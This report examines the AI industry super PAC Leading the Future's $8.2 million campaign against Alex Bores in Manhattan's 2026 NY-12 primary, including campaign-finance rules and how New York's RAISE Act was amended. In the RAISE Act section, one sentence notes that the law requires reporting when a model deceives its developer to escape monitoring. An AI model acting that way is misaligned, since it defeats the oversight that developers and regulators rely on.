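# Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in New York's 12th District, 2025–2026

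## The district, the candidates and the campaign-finance rules

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of US political committees that raises money from investors and executives in artificial intelligence and wants one federal framework for AI in place of separate state laws. On 17 November 2025 it named Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Bores was running for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th Congressional District. He had co-written the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which requires the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols. LTF spent about $8.2 million against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, spent more than that supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 4,303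 votes.

The Associated Press article *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described the race as a proxy battle over how government should treat the technology industry. It was also a familiar kind of Manhattan primary, with a retiring incumbent's chosen successor and a Kennedy on the ballot. The effect of the AI money is hard to judge without knowing how such a primary works.

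### The seat and the primary

NY-12 lies wholly in Manhattan and includes the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side, Midtown, Chelsea, Hell's Kitchen, Murray Hill and Gramercy. The local news site Hell Gate, in *Talk Congress to Me*, called it the state's richest district and one of its bluest. Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who had served in the House since 1992, won his last term in 2024 with 80.6 percent of the vote. He announced on 2 September 2025 that he would retire, saying it was time for a younger politician to represent the district.

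The district is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to go to Congress. Fortune (2026) described the primary in those terms in early June, and Lasher went on to win the general election with about 77 percent of the vote, against 20 percent for the Republican, Caroline Shinkle. A Democrat who wins such a seat can usually expect to hold it for many years, so an open seat attracts many candidates. Incumbents can still lose, however, as two Democrats in other Manhattan districts did on the night of this primary. Because the primary effectively decides the seat, an outside group's spending matters only before that vote in June.

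New York's primaries are closed, so only voters enrolled in a party may vote in its primary. Registered voters who belonged to no party, or to a different one, had until 14 February 2026 to enroll as Democrats (League of Women Voters of New York State, 2026). People registering for the first time had until 13 June, according to Oneida County's *Election Calendar*. LTF, whose donors include several prominent supporters of Donald Trump, therefore had to persuade registered Democrats.

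The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and there is no runoff. New York City's ranked-choice ballot, on which voters list candidates in order of preference, applies to city offices and not to Congress. Lasher won with just under 39 percent in a field of eight. In 2016, under the same rule, he lost a state Senate primary by 294 votes to a candidate who received 32.7 percent.

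Under the plurality rule, an attack on one front-runner can help another even if the voters it moves go to a third candidate, so the group paying for the advertisement need not recommend anyone. Lasher gains one vote relative to Bores if a voter leaves Bores for a third candidate, and two if the voter switches to Lasher.

### The candidates

Alex Bores had represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the Assembly since 2023. He holds a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir until 2019. His supporters included Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent the East Side in Congress, and Representative Pat Ryan of the Hudson Valley. Much of organized labor also endorsed him, including the state AFL-CIO, the city's Central Labor Council and the main teachers' unions.

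Micah Lasher entered the Assembly in January 2025, representing the Upper West Side, after spending most of his adult life in New York politics. He had worked for Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul, and Talking Points Memo noted that all three supported him. He also had some technology experience, having run policy and communications from 2017 to 2020 at Sidewalk Labs, an urban-design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

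Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy with a large following on social media, argued that he could reach young voters the party was losing. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, endorsed him, and his mother, Caroline Kennedy, appeared in a television advertisement for him. George Conway was a Republican lawyer before he became one of Trump's best-known critics. He promised to serve a single term and devote it to impeaching the president. Conway's campaign had raised $6.6 million by 3 June, more than any other in the race.

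*How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher who had worked with UNICEF and the US Agency for International Development, proposed lowering Medicare's eligibility age in steps until the program covered everyone. Three lesser-known candidates, Laura Dunn, Chris Diep and Patrick Timmins, were also on the ballot. Several others had dropped out, including city council member Erik Bottcher and nonprofit executive Liam Elkind, who both then endorsed Lasher.

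The leading candidates had nearly identical policies and differed mainly in emphasis. Bores could not think of a disagreement with Lasher when Naaman Zhou of *The New Yorker* asked him to name one. All four front-runners supported continued weapons sales to Israel, though only Schlossberg wanted to limit them to defensive arms. After the vote, West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* said that Conway wanted to impeach Trump, Schlossberg to make the party cool again, Bores to rein in AI companies and Lasher to restore confidence in Democrats.

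When candidates agree this much, voters choose on other grounds, and in Manhattan one of those is which side of Central Park they live on. A week before the primary, the same newspaper pointed out in *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) that West Side candidates had beaten East Side candidates in recent races. Nadler had beaten Maloney in 2022, after redistricting put the two incumbents in one district. Lasher inherited that West Side base, but The Nation (2026) suggested in early June that Bores might be emerging as the best-known candidate because AI groups on both sides were spending heavily on his race. If so, the attacks may also have helped him.

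### The rules on outside money

Federal law caps what one person may give a candidate at $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026, and bars corporations from giving to candidates. It does not limit what people or companies spend independently to help or defeat a candidate. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations to spend this way, and super PACs developed soon afterwards.

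A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. An ordinary political action committee may both contribute to candidates and spend independently, as the law professor Briffault (2012) explained in *Super PACs*. LTF is a super PAC network, and its affiliate for Democratic races, Think Big, paid for the campaign against Bores. The largest outside spender on his side was another super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Bores's own campaign, which was subject to contribution limits, had taken in about $3.7 million by 3 June. Two weeks later, Brown and colleagues put LTF's spending against him at $7.6 million, about twice as much.

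Most of this money went to independent expenditures. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the campaign-finance laws, defines these in *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* as spending on messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate. The spender must not coordinate the message with a candidate, a party or their agents, and must report the expenditure to the FEC. Issue advertising, such as an advertisement that praises AI and names no candidate, falls outside the definition and can run without that report.

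An advertisement counts as coordinated if it meets a three-part test of payment, content and conduct, according to an archived FEC brochure. Someone other than the candidate must have paid for it, its message must be of a kind the rules cover, and the spender and the campaign must have interacted in a specified way, such as through a request from the candidate. An advertisement that meets all three conditions is an in-kind contribution, which a super PAC may not make. LTF therefore could not plan its attacks with any of Bores's opponents, and Bores could not direct the groups that supported him.

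Enforcement of this ban is weak. Campaign Legal Center (2023), a nonprofit that favors stricter rules, found that the FEC had virtually never enforced it in the 13 years after *Citizens United*. During the NY-12 race, the commission could not have acted because it lacked a quorum. Its lawyers told a court in April 2026 that it had not had one since 1 May 2025 (FEC, 2026). Fines and audits need four commissioners' votes, but NOTUS reported in *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* that only two commissioners were in office and 195 enforcement matters were waiting. The journalist Levinthal found in *A most dubious anniversary* that the commission still lacked a quorum on 1 May 2026, less than eight weeks before the primary.

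The FEC's staff continued to publish financial reports, so the public record of who spent what in NY-12 is fairly good. Advertisements also had to state who paid for them and whether a candidate had authorized them, under the rules set out in the FEC's *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024). This notice names the committee, but a viewer who saw "Think Big" would have had to look up the filings to learn who was behind it.

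Campaign-finance filings sometimes do not show who originally gave the money, because part of it passes through 501(c)(4) nonprofits. These tax-exempt "social welfare" organizations may take part in campaigns as long as this is not their primary activity, according to *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. How to measure "primary" is unsettled, as the Congressional Research Service discussed in *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity*. Such groups generally do not have to disclose their donors to the public, and in 2018 the Treasury announced that they could also leave donors' names off their tax filings, according to Ballotpedia.

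Each AI network has a nonprofit of this kind. LTF's is Build American AI, and Jobs and Democracy PAC is aligned with Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic. After the primary, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that Public First Action had given Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in a single reporting period. The PAC had to disclose the transfer, but Public First Action did not have to disclose whose money it was passing on.

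### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

LTF announced on 17 November 2025 that it would target Bores. CNBC covered the announcement that morning, in a story that Newsio reposted as *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, issued a statement about it the same day. Some accounts misdate the targeting to March 2026. That date may come from *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a long article by Nancy Scola that Politico Magazine published on 6 March, though Scola wrote that the group had promised in November to go after him.

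- August 2025: LTF launches with more than $100 million in backing and announces plans to build up operations in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.
- September and October 2025: Nadler announces his retirement on 2 September. Lasher enters the race on 15 September and Bores in October.
- 17 November 2025: LTF names Bores as its first target.
- Late 2025: LTF releases its first advertisements, on races in New York and Texas. In its report on them, CNN also notes that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, have founded the rival Public First network.
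- December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act in amended form.
- 9 February 2026: Nadler endorses Lasher, a date recorded in Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*.
- 14 February 2026: The deadline passes for registered voters to switch their enrollment to the Democratic Party.
- 19 February 2026: Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), reports that Public First Action's Democratic arm is spending $450,000 for Bores. LTF's side has already spent $1.1 million against him.
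- April 2026: LTF and its affiliates announce that they have raised more than $140 million to date, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).
- 4 June 2026: The four front-runners debate on PIX11. Our Town, in *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at "Fiesty" Democratic Debate* (2026), gives the standings from a recent Emerson College poll, with Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20.
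- 13 to 21 June 2026: Early voting takes place. On 18 June a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, begins advertising for Bores, as Wimbish (2026) reports in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*.
- 23 June 2026: Lasher wins the primary and Bores comes second.
- 17 July 2026: Axios reports that a pro-AI super PAC still has $31 million for the midterms. Guardrails Alliance has nearly $400,000.
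- 15 September 2026: Bores, still a member of the Assembly, is pressing the Democratic Party to agree on a common AI policy, according to Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*.
- 3 November 2026: Lasher wins the general election.

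## What the RAISE Act required and how it was changed

Lasher co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target. Bores introduced the bill in the Assembly on 5 March 2025, and the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) lists Lasher second among its 41 sponsors. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced the matching Senate bill three weeks later. Bores and Gounardes were the lead sponsors, and in January 2026 they introduced the bills that rewrote the law to meet Governor Hochul's demands.

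### The bill passed in June 2025

The June text, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one "frontier model" and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train, using computing power worth more than $100 million. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, also counted if its computing cost more than $5 million. A startup that spent only $6 million distilling another company's model was therefore not covered. Universities were exempt for academic research.

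The bill dealt only with extreme events, not with problems such as biased hiring software or deepfakes. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

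Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol describing the company's safeguards, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous abilities. The company had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

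The strictest clause barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could sue for penalties or an injunction, but private citizens could not sue under the act.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors often sign a bill after the legislature's leaders promise to amend it in the next session. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on 11 December that Hochul's opening proposal for amending the RAISE Act crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with nearly the exact wording of SB 53, the AI safety law that California had adopted in September. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that talks seemed to stall at first because she treated the proposal as her best offer and the legislators would not accept it.

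They reached a deal, and on 19 December Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The second chamber passed the amendments on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

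The table sets the June bill beside the amended law, using the text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | All that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million |
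| Safety plan | A written protocol, published with redactions and reviewed yearly | A published framework, reviewed yearly, that describes "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects and that it must follow |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or an event such as theft of a model that shows an increased risk of it | Mainly events that have already caused death or injury |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
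| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar, but large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to collect reports and write rules |
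| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The legislators improved on Hochul's first offer in several places. Her draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident, as in California, and covered only incidents that had definitely happened. The final text restored the 72-hour deadline and added incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. It also requires companies to explain how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, as her draft had it. The amended law includes a rule on imminent danger. City & State wrote that the June bill went further and covered threats a company believed to be imminent, but the June text contains no such clause.

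The changes removed the sponsors' ban on releasing dangerous models and their test based on computing costs. City & State pointed out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little revenue, and that the cost test would also have covered Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenue.

The amended law is broader than the June bill in some respects. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of 100. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and must disclose their main owners. They also pay for the new office, DIGIT. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, a week before Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit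 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The amended law's duties had therefore not begun when NY-12 voted in June 2026.

### A stolen model under each version

A hypothetical case shows how much the definition of an incident matters. Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing to train a model and has annual revenue of $600 million, so both versions of the act cover it. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, its security staff discover that an intruder has copied the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Nobody has been hurt, but the company's own tests have shown that the model can give expert help in making a biological weapon.

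Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights was a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The theft of a model with this ability would probably qualify. The company would have until 9 a.m. on Friday to describe the theft to the attorney general and the homeland security division. If it didn't, it could face a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million if it had violated the act before.

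Under the amended law, a company whose model weights were stolen would have to report the theft only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, because otherwise it would not count as a "critical safety incident." The company would still have to follow its own published framework, which must cover the security of its weights. If it had not done so, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million.

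A month later, someone uses the stolen model to make a toxin and poisons a neighbor, who survives. Because the theft has now led to an injury, the company must report the incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has happened. If the poisoner still has the toxin and may use it again, the company must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The sponsors presented the 72-hour deadline as one of their main gains, and it was an improvement on California's 15 days. In this case, however, the state would learn of the theft a month later than under the June bill. The amended law does require a report before anyone is hurt in one situation, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

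If the same company earned $400 million a year, the June bill would still apply in full. The amended law would require it to report the poisoning, but it would not face the attorney general's penalties, which apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

### Who lobbied for changes

After the legislature passed the bill, its opponents focused on Hochul. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads from the start of June to early August 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some ads called the act bad for startups and gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Other ads, on X, warned that overregulation could eliminate thousands of technology jobs in New York.

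The AI Alliance, whose members include technology companies and universities, ran a second advertising campaign against the bill in the weeks before the signing. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) calculates from Meta's public advertising records that the campaign probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Universities therefore helped fund advertisements against the bill, even though it exempted their academic research.

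Large companies also lobbied directly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks over the amendments, and named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

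In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a release on the State Senate's website, the sponsors said, without giving a breakdown, that their opponents had spent millions. The two advertising campaigns together cost at most about $95,000, far less than the $8.2 million LTF later spent against Bores.

It is hard to tell how much any of this influenced Hochul. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she proposed her changes after the industry lobbied, but not why she proposed them. The industry also influenced her draft indirectly, because the draft copied a California law that, according to City & State, legislators there had already changed substantially at AI developers' request.

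### What each side said of the result

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", but the headlines on that article and on Field's called it "watered down" and "defanged". Gounardes was comparing the law with California's, whereas the headlines described how it had changed from the June bill. Its maximum fine of $3 million is higher than California's but one-tenth of what the June bill allowed. Bores also made the comparison with California, saying that the sponsors had shown its law, SB 53, to be "merely a first step".

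Outside supporters were pleased but wanted more. The Tech Oversight Project said that legislators had stood firm against wealthy technology executives and their super PACs. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, welcomed the New York and California laws as a starting point. It also reported that technology lobbying groups, which had resisted the act, were promising to increase pressure on lawmakers who regulated AI.

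In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a "RAISE Act 2.0", which would go further but has not become law. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require inspections by independent, state-licensed examiners and let the state limit the computing power used for training. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion over three years, including companies with no products on the market, which would close part of the gap that the revenue test opened.

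### The arguments over the law

Most large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required them to keep the promise. Gounardes argued that the act would remove the incentive to cut corners by making safety plans a legal duty, according to a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. When the Senate passed the bill, he compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

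Opponents' most public objection was the cost to business, especially to startups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raised a version of this objection in June 2025, writing that the bill might pose a risk to "smaller companies", though Anthropic had taken no official position on the bill. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Gounardes replied that this criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill to exclude small companies.

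The text supports Gounardes more than Clark. A company could become a large developer through its own training only by spending more than $100 million on computing. Clark's worry had some basis if "smaller" meant companies with little revenue, since a heavily funded startup could spend that much before selling anything. The amended law exempts such companies from most of the duties.

The sponsors also denied that the rules would be too hard for large companies to follow. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), Bores and Gounardes cited the decision by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI as proof that such safeguards were workable. That decision is good evidence that large developers can write and publish safety plans, but weaker evidence that the release bar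 is workable, because agreeing to a voluntary code does not mean accepting a $30 million penalty for misjudging a risk.

Hochul's complaint about specificity was stronger. The June bill defined critical harm with numbers but left "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards" undefined. A developer would have had to decide before release whether a court might later call its risk unreasonable, when there was little agreement on how to measure such risks. Laws on dangerous products often rely on standards of reasonableness, and Gounardes's comparison with car safety is consistent with that, but carmakers can draw on decades of crash tests and court decisions. Hochul's solution was to remove the ban on release, although the state could have kept it and had a regulator define the terms.

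Some critics predicted that developers would withhold their best models from New York. That became much less plausible once California had a similar law, because a company avoiding both states would give up two of the country's largest markets.

The remaining objection was that separate state laws would leave companies with conflicting rules, which is also LTF's argument for a single federal framework. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (September 2025), Bores and Gounardes had stressed how closely their bill resembled SB 53. Hochul's rewrite made the two laws more similar still, and where they differ, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. For example, a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. The amended law also allows New York's office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. The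 objection is stronger as a prediction of what would happen if many more states passed laws with different definitions and deadlines.

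## Why Leading the Future chose Bores first

When LTF named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act. LTF was therefore objecting to the June bill, which would have banned the release of dangerous models and allowed penalties of up to $30 million. It called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow the country down and help China win the AI race, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. LTF also accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting that morning by the progressive news site Common Dreams.

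These criticisms are about who should regulate AI and how quickly American companies can develop it. None of them identifies a clause that LTF wanted removed.

LTF also warned other politicians that it would "aggressively oppose" those in any state who played "political games" with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Bores replied on X that the group was going after someone with a master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly ten years in the technology industry. If LTF feared regulation by people who understood the business, he wrote, its backers were "telling on themselves". He added a link to his fundraising page.

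### One national law in place of state laws

When it launched in August, LTF promised to oppose policies that it thought would hold back innovation, give China the lead or delay AI's benefits, according to the launch statement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It also promised to oppose the people who supported those policies. LTF's leaders are Zac Moffatt, who founded a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. They warned at the launch that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

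The patchwork argument is that AI companies usually offer the same model in every state, so if many states pass their own laws, a developer has to satisfy all of them, and one strict state can in effect decide what people elsewhere may use. The June bill's ban on release was most open to this objection, because a company whose model fell under the ban would have had to withhold it from New York or change it for everyone. A single federal framework would solve the problem only if it preempted, or overrode, state laws.

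Congress had not passed such a framework. In 2025 the industry twice failed to persuade it to stop states from regulating AI, as NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported. Then, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress or the courts. Trump also proposed a framework that would bar states from writing their own AI rules, but it had made little progress by June 2026.

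Opponents of preemption worried that states would lose their laws before Congress wrote replacements. Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic helped fund, opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal safeguards exist. The delay in Congress made this concern somewhat more credible. Adam Kovacevich, head of the center-left technology trade group Chamber of Progress, saw little effort to write federal standards before the midterms, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), a National Public Radio story.

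An LTF spokesperson told The New Republic that any claim that the group opposes regulation was "flat wrong". In NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, Vlasto said that LTF wanted a national framework with strong guardrails to protect children, other users and communities. Neither said what those guardrails would require of a developer, so it is hard to compare LTF's preferred law with New York's.

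LTF's objection to the bill explains why it noticed Bores, but explains its later actions less well. In a June 2026 story carried by Newsday, the Associated Press reported that LTF had accepted the amended RAISE Act but still called Bores's views extreme. LTF spent about $7 million of its $8.2 million against him after mid-February, by which time Hochul had signed the act and the sponsors had introduced her amendments.

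LTF wanted light federal rules and could reply that it was trying to stop what Bores would do in Congress, though it had much the same reason to keep Lasher out of the House. Bores wanted Congress to tax companies' use of AI and to require large developers to be open about their safety tests, and his own team called the RAISE Act a first step.

### Why LTF left Lasher alone

Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but LTF did not campaign against him. He told Dollars & Sense for *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* that he was the candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence". He went further than Bores on data centers by supporting a moratorium on building them. Brad Carson, who runs the Public First network that spent millions for Bores, told the Associated Press that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "we win either way".

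Some people on the industry's side noticed the same problem. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote the day after the primary that it was reasonable to argue that LTF should have backed Bores. He suggested that Lasher might damage the industry's priorities more, according to Politico. LTF may not have known Lasher's view on data centers when it chose its target in November, but it could have found out that he was one of the RAISE Act's sponsors.

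The closest LTF has come to explaining its choice is Vlasto's description of Bores as an "outlier". He told Nancy Scola that LTF's first advertisement was meant to place Bores outside a bipartisan group of serious people who see AI's promise. He also said that Bores belonged to a "doomer" ecosystem. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Vlasto associated this group with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some of its members believe AI could threaten human survival. Fortune (2025) reported that LTF had planned from its launch to counter such warnings, including those of the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

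Scola reports that Bores raised about $420,000 from donors affiliated with AI safety groups in the last quarter of 2025, and another $364,000 from employees of major AI companies. But that quarter includes the six weeks after LTF's announcement, when Bores was using the attack to raise money, so the totals don't show how much support he had from these donors when LTF chose him. In his remarks, Vlasto also did not mention Lasher, who had put his name to the same bill about AI catastrophes.

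By June 2026 LTF was giving a different reason. Vlasto said LTF had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and groups they funded would spend millions to elect Bores. An LTF spokesperson told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. But LTF chose Bores and spent against him before Anthropic's money arrived. LTF named him in November and advertised against him in December. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in February, and the network first spent money for Bores days later. Anthropic had not endorsed the RAISE Act when the legislature passed it. Its money may explain why LTF kept spending in the spring.

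Bores differed most clearly from Lasher in having written the bill and led it through the Assembly, where Lasher was one of 41 sponsors. Bores also made AI regulation the center of his campaign. Gounardes had led the bill in the Senate, but he was not running for this seat. If LTF wanted to punish one of the bill's leaders in a congressional election, Bores was the obvious choice.

### Making an example of one legislator

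In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Kovacevich said LTF wanted politicians to know that it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. On this account, LTF could ignore Lasher, a co-sponsor, because co-sponsors are easier to replace than the legislator who writes a bill, and they have nothing to co-sponsor if nobody is willing to write the next one.

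Before the vote, several people had described the campaign as intimidation. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, said that LTF's real goal was to "scare other legislators into submission". Bores said much the same. His communications strategist, Alyssa Cass, said that LTF wanted members of Congress to expect "complete political destruction" if they tried to regulate AI. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who paid for advertising in support of Bores, said he got involved because of "OpenAI’s threats to make examples of candidates". In an article for The Nation a week before the primary, Bores (2026) again described political destruction as a possible consequence of giving the public a say over AI.

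All of these people wanted Bores to win or supported the laws that LTF opposed, and the accusation helped them by angering voters and donors. Kovacevich is a better witness on this point because he leads an industry group and openly scorned the other side's attempts to present Bores's defeat as a success. Molly White, an independent researcher who is critical of the technology industry, gave another reason in Michigan Public's story. She thought one junior member of Congress would have little effect on federal AI law, so the super PACs on both sides had more to gain by sending a message to other candidates.

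Three of LTF's actions fit the accusation that it wanted to frighten politicians, although LTF said only that it would oppose those whose policies it disliked, as any political group might. First, it named Bores seven months before the primary, which gave him time to raise money from the attack and would have made little sense if LTF had cared only about beating him. Second, it combined the announcement with a threat to politicians in other states. Third, it released its first advertisement against Bores at the same time as one supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. Vlasto told Scola that LTF had wanted an "initial contrast" to show how "out of whack" Bores's policy was. A contrast with a candidate in Texas might have been useful to politicians and donors elsewhere, but not to voters in Manhattan.

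LTF may also have wanted to influence Hochul. She was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act on 17 November, and LTF's first advertisement attacked the bill while she was negotiating over it. An attack on the bill's author could have shown her how much the industry was prepared to spend. This is an inference from the dates, and she may have paid no attention.

Targeting Bores had a weakness as a warning to other legislators. Lasher was among the candidates most likely to benefit from the attacks, and his victory would send another sponsor of the RAISE Act to Congress. Legislators could conclude that supporting AI regulation was safe as long as someone else took the lead.

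### The Fairshake model

When LTF launched, SiliconANGLE, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the group hoped to emulate Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry funded to elect friendly members of Congress in 2024. Crypto super PACs spent more than $130 million in that election. They helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of crypto, and helped elect other Democrats, including Senators Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

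Follow the Crypto's *Elections*, which tracks spending by all the crypto super PACs, lists 71 candidates whose races the PACs tried to influence. They got the result they wanted for 58. That figure overstates their power because the list includes incumbents such as Tom Emmer of Minnesota and Tom Cole of Oklahoma, who were in little danger of losing. Bores's case is closer to those of the Democrats whom the crypto groups opposed.

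| Democrat opposed in 2024 | Office sought | Crypto spending against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter | Senate, California | $10.0 million | Lost the primary |
| Jamaal Bowman | House, New York | $2.1 million | Lost the primary |
| Cori Bush | House, Missouri | $1.4 million | Lost the primary |
| Elizabeth Warren | Senate, Massachusetts | $0.4 million | Won |
| Anthony Daniels | House, Alabama | $0.2 million | Lost the primary runoff |

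Porter is the closest precedent. Like Bores, she was one of several Democrats seeking an open seat, and the crypto industry spent heavily against her in the primary. LTF's $8.2 million against Bores was nearly four times what the crypto groups had spent against Bowman in another New York House primary. Four of these five Democrats lost, which does not prove that the attacks caused their defeats, but other politicians might not have wanted to risk a similar attack.

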